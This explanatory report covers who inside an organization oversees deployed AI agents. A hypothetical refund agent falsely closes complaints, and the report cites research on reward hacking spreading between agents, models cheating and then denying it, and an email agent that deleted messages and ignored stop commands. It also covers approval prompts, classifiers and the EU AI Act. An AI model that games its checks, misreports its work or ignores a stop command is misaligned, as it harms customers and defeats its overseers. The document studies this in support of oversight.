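The example is invented, but agents do behave like this when a simple check decides whether their work counts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests counted as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anything from their teammates. A complaint status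 that managers count is a similar check, although agents may cheat more or less often in customer service than in Vaid's tasks. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 unverified user complaints about misbehaving agents, and its classifier labeled 87 of them as faking a metric.

The broken lamp would probably get through most of the retailer's reviews:

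- **Security** finds that the agent's own account changed a status field, which its permissions allow. An alert for complaints that close without a refund or a replacement would expose the failure. Writing that alert requires knowing how customer service works, and security staff seldom have a reason to learn this.
- **Privacy** finds that the agent read the right customer's order and nothing else. More evidence about data would not help, because the agent used the data properly.
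- **Legal** might conclude that the retailer broke a promise to pay, if it knew about the promise. It would need a sample of what the agent promised, matched against payments. Otherwise it has to wait for a customer to sue or a regulator to write.
- **Compliance** could go either way. If the policy requires an answer within two days and a recorded outcome, every false closure passes. If an officer instead traces closed complaints to the payment records, or phones the customers, the failure is easy to recognize.
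- **Product** sees complaints closing faster. Ratings may rise too, because the retailer asks for a rating when a complaint closes, and at that moment the customer still believes that the refund is coming. The team would need to look at how many customers write again about the same order a few weeks later.
- **Executives** see a lower cost per complaint. One figure that might worry them is a rise in the number of customers who ask their bank to reverse a payment. Finance has that figure and may well read it as a fraud problem.

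Compliance's chance of finding false closures depends on how common they are. If 7% of closed complaints are false closures, a random sample of 50 has about a 97% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.93^50). If only 1% are, the chance falls to about 39%, so compliance could easily miss an occasional problem even if the officer investigates every sampled case properly.

The product team can do better because it can check every complaint by matching records. Suppose the agent closes 1,000 complaints about broken or missing goods in a week, and the retailer's systems show a refund or replacement shipment for 930 of them. A person then reads the other 70. Some will have been properly resolved without either, for instance because the customer found the parcel behind the door, but the broken lamp will be among them. This check isn't technically difficult, but somebody has to suspect that "resolved"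 might be wrong and have time to investigate a number that everyone is pleased with.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor way to find out. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

Reopening the 70 complaints may not end the problem either. Vaid found that 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, including agents that rarely cheated alone. The rate was still 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. So if the refund agent reads old complaints to learn how to handle new ones, the product team should remove the false closures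 from the records the agent reads, as well as pay the customers. A compliance officer who considers the matter closed once the customers are paid would miss this.

### Which risks organizations work on

The survey behind the AI Index also covered which AI risks organizations consider relevant and which they actively mitigate. Stanford HAI published figures for 15 risks, and these are the six that most respondents considered relevant, along with explainability, which means being able to give reasons for what a system does:

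| Risk | Considered relevant | Actively mitigated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 3 points |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 11 points |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 10 points |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 10 points |
| Infringement of intellectual property | 51% | 40% | 11 points |
| Autonomous or unintended system actions | 44% | 29% | 15 points |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% | 13 points |

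Of the 15 risks, autonomous or unintended actions show the largest gap between the share of organizations that consider the risk relevant and the share that are actively mitigating it. If every organization that mitigates a risk also considers it relevant, about a third of those that consider unintended actions relevant are not actively mitigating them. The same calculation gives 15% for cybersecurity and 4% for inaccuracy.

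This is probably partly because cybersecurity, regulatory compliance and privacy each have a department with its own budget. Inaccuracy usually has no department, but product teams can test for wrong answers and users notice many of them. Unintended actions have no department and are often hard to see. However, some of the organizations may not use agents yet, so they could consider the risk relevant for the future but have nothing to mitigate today. The category was new in this edition of the survey, so there is no earlier figure to show whether the difference is shrinking.

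Some of the 29% may also have weak measures, because respondents judged for themselves what counts as mitigation. A company could say yes because it had told its agent not to exceed a limit. The 56% who did not name unintended actions as a relevant risk may be a bigger concern, since they presumably have nobody looking for such actions.

The number of reported incidents has the same limitation. In the survey, 8% of organizations said they had experienced an AI incident in 2025, 87% said they had not, and 5% did not know. A retailer with thousands of false closures would honestly answer no if all its departments believed the agent was doing well.

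### Choosing a model also settles much of its behavior

When a company buys a model, it also gets the model's tendencies, which vary widely between models. Instructions and permissions can limit them. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security startup Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages each model's results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%.

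Cheating in this test includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent tasked with freeing up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The refund agent's false closures would also fit this broad definition.

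Buyers can learn only a limited amount about a model from who supplies it. According to Gray Swan, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Rates also vary by version. Faisal gives 14.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 4.1% for its Opus 5.5. A comparison made at purchase can therefore be out of date after the next upgrade, and nobody may repeat the comparison if the upgrade seems routine.

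These figures may not predict the retailer's own complaints. The scenarios come from 11 test environments, which need not resemble customer service, and each result is only a rough estimate. According to Faisal, the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be as low as 1.2% or as high as 7.8%, so small differences between models may be due to chance, but chance cannot plausibly explain a difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says that it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

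It is unclear who at the retailer would compare such figures before purchase. The head of engineering chooses the model and would normally compare ability, speed and price. Flash is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models, so Gemini 3.8 Flash could look attractive for a customer chat. Legal would read the contract, and privacy would read the supplier's data terms. The product team would test the model, but a short trial with a few friendly testers might not produce a false closure, or might produce one that looks like good service.

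Security is the function most likely to look at a safety test, but it may look at one that doesn't measure cheating. The tracker also measures *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on this test, although the Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs. A security team that ranked the candidates only by resistance to attack could, in good faith, recommend a model that cheats at least ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra.

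Buyers have also had few published safety results to compare. Stanford HAI found that almost all leading developers publish results on common tests of ability, but most entries in its table of common safety and responsibility tests were empty. Of the seven models it examined, only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of those tests. Developers do run safety tests internally, but they rarely publish the results in a form that lets customers compare models. Stanford HAI also reports that the average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. So until recently, a head of engineering who wanted to consider cheating rates may have had no good figures to use. Public comparisons make ignoring those rates harder to excuse, but somebody still has to make the comparisons part of the purchasing decision.

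### When specialists get to see a system

*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) draws on interviews with six German officials from six agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal). In these agencies, data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility each had a dedicated unit or officer, often outside the normal project hierarchy. These specialists had considerable authority, including the power to veto projects.

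The project teams consulted the officials at particular events, such as when a project started, used a new kind of data, moved from a first trial to an internal prototype, or added a feature. The officials generally did not see oversight as continuing after approval. At the retailer, the false closures might begin three months after launch, when the product manager adds "close complaints promptly" to the agent's instructions. This change involves no new data or feature, so under similar rules nobody would call the specialists.

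Some officials also described what they called "self-censorship". Relations with the compliance units were often adversarial, and approval could take several rounds of changes, so teams reduced the scope of their projects before the specialists saw them. This partly shows that the veto works, since a team that drops its request for card numbers because the privacy specialists would refuse it has made the agent safer before any review. But the specialists also learn less about what the team hopes to do later. A team that expects opposition also has little reason to mention that the agent did something strange in a trial, especially if no form requires it.

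Schmitz and colleagues found well-established oversight mostly where the law required it, and only one of the six officials named an AI-specific body with formal authority. This helps explain the blind spot, since the law gave these agencies people to look for data protection problems but nobody to look for an agent that does the wrong thing unnoticed. Staff in the operating departments would see the results, but they already had heavy workloads and regarded tasks such as developing measures to evaluate a model as a further burden.

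Six interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. All six officials had attended a course on AI in the public sector that one of the researchers coordinated, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues. Companies also have more freedom than German agencies to reorganize their reviews. Still, any organization's review can miss changes in an agent's behavior if it happens only at set events, because the behavior can change between those events.

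One remedy is to employ people who look at an AI system as a whole. Large technology companies tried this years before agents were common, and older interview studies describe the results. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed industry practitioners and found that fairness work could be neglected because nobody was sure whose role it was. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed technology workers whose task was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organized around product launches. Their concerns were also hard to quantify, while company goals depended on metrics, and frequent reorganizations separated them from the colleagues they relied on.

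AI-specific governance roles have become more common since these studies were done, so the studies describe how companies used to work. The problem with numbers still applies at the retailer, however. From the first day, the dashboard shows how long complaints take to close. It shows what share of closed complaints the agent actually resolved only if someone builds a comparison with refunds and shipments. Until then, a specialist who argues for a slower, more honest agent can offer only an opinion, while the product manager has data on closing times.

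### Noticing a problem and having the power to fix it

Even a function that notices a failure may be unable to correct it. Simons and Broniatowski (July 2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, examined this using the AI Risk Management Framework, guidance from the US standards agency NIST. Instead of real managers, the test used a language model, GPT-5.5, which wrote all 120 responses while playing managers at a lender. A language model also scored the responses.

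The model played four roles, which were a top executive, an executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager and the owner of the system. It applied the framework to two systems. One was a statistical model that scores the risk of a loan, and the other was an AI assistant for underwriters, the employees who judge loan applications. Each role faced three problems with each system:

- a borderline decision against an applicant, with a weak justification
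- an apparent disadvantage for a legally protected group, with no clear source
- a gradual change in how employees used the system, combined with too much reliance on it.

The model wrote five responses for each combination. All 120 received full marks for understanding the role, turning the framework into suitable activities and identifying who was responsible for what. They differed by role in whether they connected the problem to someone who could change something and brought the decision back to the people who had to carry it out. All 30 responses for the top executive did both, as did 19 for the business-line executive, 6 for the middle manager and 3 for the system owner.

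The scorer then judged whether each response would plausibly make harm less likely or less severe. Paperwork and dashboards did not count by themselves. Only 22 of the 120 responses met the standard, 17 for the loan-scoring model and 5 for the assistant. A manager can adjust a loan-scoring model's thresholds and error rates. The assistant's risks came largely from how underwriters relied on it, which is harder to change.

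The results for the assistant also varied with the kind of problem. When a protected group seemed to be at a disadvantage, 15 of 20 responses produced useful oversight and 4 plausibly reduced the risk. When employees gradually came to rely on the assistant too much, 7 responses produced useful oversight and none plausibly reduced the risk. Unequal treatment has a law, a compliance process and a department to handle it, while gradual overreliance, much like the false closures at the retailer, has none of these by default.

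This is weak evidence about real companies, and Simons and Broniatowski say they did not set out to predict how real managers would act. The top executive's perfect score is nearly true by definition, since top executives have authority. A language model that learned from business writing may also repeat that writing's assumptions about who can do what. The test is more useful for carefully working through where a framework could fail. It was probably too optimistic in one respect, because the simulated managers always knew who could decide, while a fifth of the respondents in ISACA's poll did not know who was ultimately responsible for AI.

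At the retailer, the first people to notice the false closures would probably be the employees who answer customers' angry second messages. These employees can refund customers one at a time, but they cannot change the target for closing speed, reword the agent's instructions or choose another model. The managers who can make those changes see only a chart of complaints closing faster than ever.

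## Who decides once an AI agent is running?

When an organization approves an agent, it approves a specific model, a set of permissions, some instructions, and a rule about which actions need a person's consent. Other people can change any of these later, usually in the course of ordinary work. For example, an administrator connects an account, a developer rewords an instruction, or the supplier ships an update. None of them overrules whoever gave the approval, and most would not say they had decided anything, but after six months the agent may be quite different from the one the organization approved.

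### Borrowed permissions

An agent needs an account to open a database or use a payment tool, and the account determines what the agent can do there. Creating a separate account with narrow permissions takes longer than letting the agent use an employee's login or an account that several programs already share. An agent that uses an existing account gets all of its permissions, including any the company granted years ago for another purpose.

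Suppose an engineer at the retailer connects the refund agent through a supervisor's account, because that account already works with the refund tool. The retailer approved refunds of up to $100, but the tool lets supervisors refund up to $2,000. Only the agent's instructions now limit refunds to $100, although nobody decided to weaken that limit.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals about agents' access in January 2026. Baron (2026), who wrote the report, discloses that Aembit paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. Aembit sells software for managing agents' access, so it benefits if readers find current arrangements inadequate.

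Respondents could give several answers about whose identity an agent uses when it acts. An account for an application was the most common, at 52%, but 43% mentioned shared accounts and 31% a human user's identity. Only 36% said that an agent had an identity of its own. Asked how their organization typically determines what an agent can reach, they answered:

| How the organization sets an agent's access | Share |
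|---|---|
| Predefined rules or automation logic | 25% |
| Permissions of the person making the request | 23% |
| The agent's own permissions | 18% |
| A shared or generic account | 11% |
| No explicit limits | 4% |
| Unsure | 16% |

Giving an agent the requester's permissions can be sensible. An agent that looks up personnel records for an employee should see no more than that employee may see. But if the requester may do much more than the task requires, as with the supervisor's account, the agent gets too much access. In the survey, 52% of respondents said that agents sometimes or often inherit access meant for a person or another system, and 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need.

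Borrowed accounts also make it harder to find out what happened. Only 32% of respondents could very clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. Baron's summary describes the other 68% as unable to distinguish them clearly, which is too strong because some may do so fairly well. At the retailer, though, the log would show that the supervisor had paid the refunds.

The survey also asked who is the main owner of agents' access and who answers for unintended actions. A dash means Baron gives no figure.

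| Function or person | Owns agents' access | Answers for an unintended action |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 28% | 28% (security and IT together) |
| Development or engineering | 21% | 25% |
| IT | 19% | Included with security |
| Identity and access team | 9% | – |
| Business or product owner | – | 18% |
| Several teams together | – | 9% |
| The user who started the agent | – | 6% |
| No clear owner | 9% | – |
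| Unsure | – | 15% |

The figures show that different companies have chosen different owners of AI agent access, and only 9% said they had no clear owner. This is weak support for Baron's conclusion that ownership is fragmented, and for the claim in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* that at most companies nobody knows who the owner is.

More worryingly, security, IT and identity teams own access in 56% of the organizations, but security and IT answer for unintended actions in only 28%. A product owner may therefore have to answer for a $2,000 refund that was possible only because of a choice somebody in IT made. However, the respondents all work in IT or security and may be inclined to blame other teams. The sample is also too small to establish that security owns access more often than engineering does.

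### Vendor defaults and administrators' settings

Suppliers set a product's default behavior, and they can change it after a customer has approved the product. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI developer Anthropic, used to ask its user before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several plans would start in "auto mode" from August 14. In this mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews risky actions in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

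Enterprise plan customers at first had to choose auto mode themselves. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it is now the default for all interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, if the customer has a recent version. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the product on November 12, lists a few exceptions, such as sessions started by a script and a configuration for US health data.

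Suppose a company approved Claude Code in June 2026 on the understanding that a developer would confirm each command. By December, a classifier confirms most commands unless somebody has changed a setting. This arrangement may well be safer, for reasons discussed below, but the company's committee never considered it.

The administrator is best placed to notice the change. Anthropic promised to email Enterprise administrators beforehand, and they can set the starting mode for the whole company or turn auto mode off. Garner Health, one of Anthropic's customers, used these settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. An administrator who ignores the email is also making a decision, because Anthropic's choice then takes effect. Unless someone has passed on the committee's conditions, the administrator has no reason to think the email is more than routine.

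In Claude Code, administrators can also enforce a committee's limits with deny rules, which block an action in every mode, even the one that skips nearly all other checks. A committee that never wants an agent to touch the production database should therefore ask for a deny rule and for proof that it works.

### Instructions that developers write

Many limits are hard to turn into such rules. Developers often write them in a text file named CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads as instructions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules in these files with the product's built-in controls. An automated classifier found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules. Two people checked a sample and found that only about 35% of the matches were correct and that the classifier had missed none, so the true share is probably closer to 6%.

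The share is so low because controls often cannot express a rule's full condition. The classifier typically missed this, counting a match whenever a control could block the command or file in a rule. For example, "Never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which no permission setting inspects. A rule that the backend may read certain data but never write it depends on what the program is doing.

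These limits are therefore only instructions, in a file that a developer can usually edit as easily as any other text. At the retailer, a product manager changed the agent's behavior by adding one line asking it to "close complaints promptly." The product manager had more influence over the agent that day than anyone who had reviewed it.

### Tools and models that nobody reviewed

Employees also adopt AI tools on their own. Someone in customer service might pay for a personal AI assistant and connect it to a work mailbox. In a few minutes and without review, that person has decided whether to adopt a tool, which model to use, what to use it for, what data it can access and when to launch it. The company's central settings don't apply to a personal account, and its security staff may be unable to switch the assistant off.

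It is hard to say how common this is. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on 66 interviews covering 58 companies that use its models, describes bottom-up experimentation as a main way businesses adapt to AI, alongside automation from the top and reorganization. Managers presumably welcome much of this experimentation, so it isn't a measure of unapproved use. Surveys of IT and security staff tend to miss unapproved use, since these staff can report only on the agents they know about. The Cloud Security Alliance's figures may therefore describe the better-controlled agents that companies run.

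A model update can change how an approved agent behaves without altering its permissions or instructions. Vaid's experiments on cheating, described in the previous section, put several models in the same situation and give an idea of how much the model matters. After seeing one teammate's accepted cheat, 96% of agents using GPT-5.6 Luna cheated, compared with 58% of those using GPT-5.6 Terra. In a similar test, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty task in all 84 cases and never cheated. Luna and Terra are from the same developer and generation, so whoever should review a new model might never hear of a switch between them.

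### How much protection does a click provide?

In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 53% of respondents said their organizations used human approval or review for AI agents' high-impact actions. Policy restrictions were slightly more common, at 59%, while 32% had automatic checks that run as the agent acts, and 39% chose "logging and post-action monitoring only". Respondents could select several answers, so this last group probably includes organizations that treat some agents more strictly than others.

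Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's figures from August 2026. An earlier company article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rate at 93%. This rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they are willing to refuse when they have something substantial to judge.

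Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An employee at the retailer who approves large refunds all day may similarly become less likely to catch a bad one as the day goes on.

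Many users stop approving actions one by one. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Gusto, another of Anthropic's customers, adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. So a company may require a person to approve every command while many of its engineers have switched the prompts off.

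Users who let an agent act without approving each step may still be watching it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in, which could be a better use of their attention.

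People can only watch so much, though. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents produced.

People may also defer to an agent on decisions they believe are their own. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts a statistical task and an AI agent to help. The task included four decisions with two defensible options each, and a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. This suggests that an expert's signature is weak evidence of a second,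 independent opinion, although following the agent here was not an error, since both options were defensible.

### The case for automatic checks

In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, regardless of how long the session had lasted. The testers had refused only six of the 116 commands it let through. Requiring the testers' approval as well would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands by less than one percentage point.

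The comparison is probably biased in the classifier's favor, because the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose. A developer protecting a real database would presumably read more carefully. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the two groups may have involved different people doing different work, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption.

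An older test is closer to the failures at issue here, and the classifier did worse on it. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to go further than its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly counted the user as having consented to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier might count this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

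Automatic checks look better than tired approvers for large numbers of routine actions, and a person's time is better spent on the few that could do serious damage. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems. But an automatic check also moves decisions to whoever writes its rules. Claude Code's classifier comes with more than twenty rules, on things like mass deletion and sending data outside the company, and customers can add their own. The default rules were written for software work. If the retailer used a similar check, someone who understands refunds would have to think to add a rule against getting around the limit by giving two $90 refunds for one $180 complaint.

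### Why approving actions one at a time is not enough

The split refund also shows that approving each payment carefully isn't enough. Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that a series of individually approved operations can produce an outcome that nobody authorized. If an employee had approved each $90 payment separately, the record would show two correct approvals, and the retailer would still have paid $180 without the review it wanted. To catch this, the approver would need to see the whole complaint and the total paid so far.

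An approval can also influence what other agents do. In Vaid's experiments, agents could pass one faulty test only by breaking an explicit rule. When working alone, 7% broke the rule, and 4% did after seeing only honest work in a shared record. When the record showed that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% broke it.

Rejecting cheats reduced copying much less than one might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid offers two explanations for the spread, both probably partly right: the "accepted" label works as permission, and the cheat itself shows a method that passes the test. Rejection removes the permission, but agents can still see the method in the record.

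At the retailer, an employee might refuse a refund because the agent invented a confirmation that the parcel was returned. This protects the money, but the invented note may remain in the case history that other agents read. The employee who approves refunds probably can't delete it, because engineering controls those records. Somebody therefore needs authority over the records agents learn from as well as their actions. Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat would stop it from spreading to other agents, so this remedy is plausible but unproven.

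An objection may come too late if other agents have already seen a cheat accepted. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of the others cheated if the cheat had no label yet, but 82% did if the record already showed it as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, so that agents cannot tailor their answers to the tests.

These experiments put agents under unusual pressure, because every honest solution failed the faulty test. They all involved programming, most used a single model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Customer service agents might copy one another less. But a retailer that lets its agents learn from past cases has created the kind of shared record that cheating spread through in the experiments. It should test whether cheating spreads among its own agents before assuming that its approvers would contain it.

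### The right to stop an agent and the means to do it

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had the right to stop an AI agent but at first could not. She was using OpenClaw, which ran on her own computer, to sort her email. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. The instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

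Yue's real inbox was much larger. It filled the agent's working memory, so the software compressed the earlier conversation to make room. The compression dropped her instruction, and the agent began deleting hundreds of emails. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, she repeatedly told it to stop, but it carried on. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut down the processes.

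Yue clearly had the right to stop an agent on her own computer from deleting her own email, and few people know more about how such systems fail. But her stop command was another message to the agent and worked only if the agent followed it, while shutting down the processes did not depend on the agent's response. Afterwards the agent apologized and recorded a rule to get explicit approval before acting. That rule was also an instruction, so it offered less protection than removing the agent's permission to delete email.

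Organizations can stop or restrict a running agent in several ways that don't rely on the agent itself. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 49% could disable the identity an agent uses, 49% could cancel its active access tokens, and 42% could shut down the computing environment it runs in. One third could change its access rules in real time. Manual intervention was the only method for 21%, and 7% had no clear method.

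Of the respondents, 29% were very confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access, 35% were moderately confident, 20% were slightly confident, 10% were not confident and 6% were unsure. The survey did not test these answers, and a person can be confident about a procedure that nobody has tried at night or under pressure. A drill in which the on-call engineer switches the agent off would show how long it takes and whether it works.

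Somebody also has to notice the problem before they can stop an agent, and Yue happened to be looking. Claude Code's auto mode partly substitutes for this by returning the session to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in total. If nobody is available to ask, as in a session started by a script, the process ends. This safeguard works only for actions that the classifier flags as dangerous, so it would not have stopped the refund agent from falsely closing complaints.

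Borrowed accounts also make an agent harder to stop. If the refund agent uses the supervisor's login, disabling that login locks the supervisor out too. If it uses an account that also runs the warehouse's shipping software, disabling that account stops deliveries. Because this disrupts far more than the agent, the on-call engineer will want someone senior to agree first. Giving the agent its own account would make the decision much easier, but the engineer who connected it months earlier was probably thinking only about getting it to work.

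## What do laws and regulators require?

The law usually holds an organization responsible for what its AI system does and lets the organization choose who inside it makes the decisions. Some rules also require a named person, a reviewer independent of the team that wants the system, someone with the power to stop it, or monitoring after approval. Few rules require all four, and most cover only certain uses, such as hiring and lending, or certain organizations, such as banks and government agencies.

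### The organization pays, whoever decided

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction after the trip, but Air Canada refused.

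Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

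The chatbot had contradicted its operator's policy without an attacker being involved, so this was an alignment-relevant failure or something very close to one. The tribunal considered whether the company had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and did not examine which department had chosen the chatbot, written its content or tested it. If the retailer's refund agent promised a customer $180, the retailer's argument that its legal department had never seen the agent's instructions would probably fail.

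The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts, but the principle that a company is responsible for what it tells its customers long predates chatbots. Liability is a weak guide to who should decide what inside the company, because a loss of C$812 is too small to justify hiring a tester, and customers who never learn that the chatbot was wrong do not sue.

### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

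The EU's AI Act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Article 26 sets the duties of *deployers*, the Act's word for organizations that use such a system in their work.

These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 26, but it requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on the article, so deployers should eventually learn in more detail what the Commission expects.

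A further concession exempts high-risk systems from the duties if an organization starts using them before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, regardless. The exemption gives a company with an older system a reason to describe a new model version as a minor update. The engineers who want to install the new version are also the people best placed to judge whether the change is minor.

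Suppose the retailer also uses an agent to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Article 26* page requires the retailer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. The duty refers to natural persons, so assigning it to a committee or a department would not be enough. According to the IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, teams tend to assume that an organizational chart proves oversight. A chart shows that a recruiter reports to the head of human resources, but not whether the recruiter understands the ranking or may overrule it.

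Article 26 does not require the overseer to be independent. It expressly leaves the deployer free to organize its own resources, so the overseer can report to the manager who bought the agent and wants it to succeed.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that an overseer can disregard or override the output, or interrupt the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to suspend use, and to inform the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. This duty falls on the organization, and the article does not specify whether the overseer may suspend use alone or needs someone's approval first.

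Deployers must also monitor the system in operation and keep its logs for at least six months. They monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes. If those instructions don't mention that the agent might skip attachments and still record the application as fully reviewed, the retailer could follow them carefully and miss the failure. An overseer with the skills described in Article 14 should be more likely to notice it, because that article covers detecting "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance".

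Banks and other financial institutions fulfill the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law. Under Article 27, public bodies, some private providers of public services, and organizations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. They must describe, among other things, their human oversight and internal governance arrangements, which comes closest to a requirement to write down who decides what.

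An employee can also change the company's legal position without meaning to. If someone in human resources starts ranking applicants with a general-purpose assistant, the retailer may become the *provider* of a high-risk system under Article 25, with far heavier duties than a deployer. Under the 2026 amendment, the original supplier doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The retailer would then have a provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfill them.

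The refund agent is almost certainly not high-risk, so none of these duties would apply to it, even after 2027, but two lighter duties already apply. The agent's provider must make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The provider is probably the retailer itself, because it built the agent on a bought model. The retailer must also take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. Before the 2026 amendment weakened this second duty, organizations had to *ensure* a sufficient level of understanding, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains.

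### What protected independence looks like

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), contains a much stronger model of independence. Public bodies must appoint a *data protection officer*, as must organizations whose core activities involve monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. The officer advises on data protection, monitors compliance and deals with the regulator.

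Articles 38 and 39 require the organization to involve the officer early in anything that concerns personal data and to provide the resources the job needs. The organization may not instruct the officer on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalize the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. An overseer under the AI Act has none of these protections, so a recruiter who suspends a popular hiring agent is protected only by ordinary employment law.

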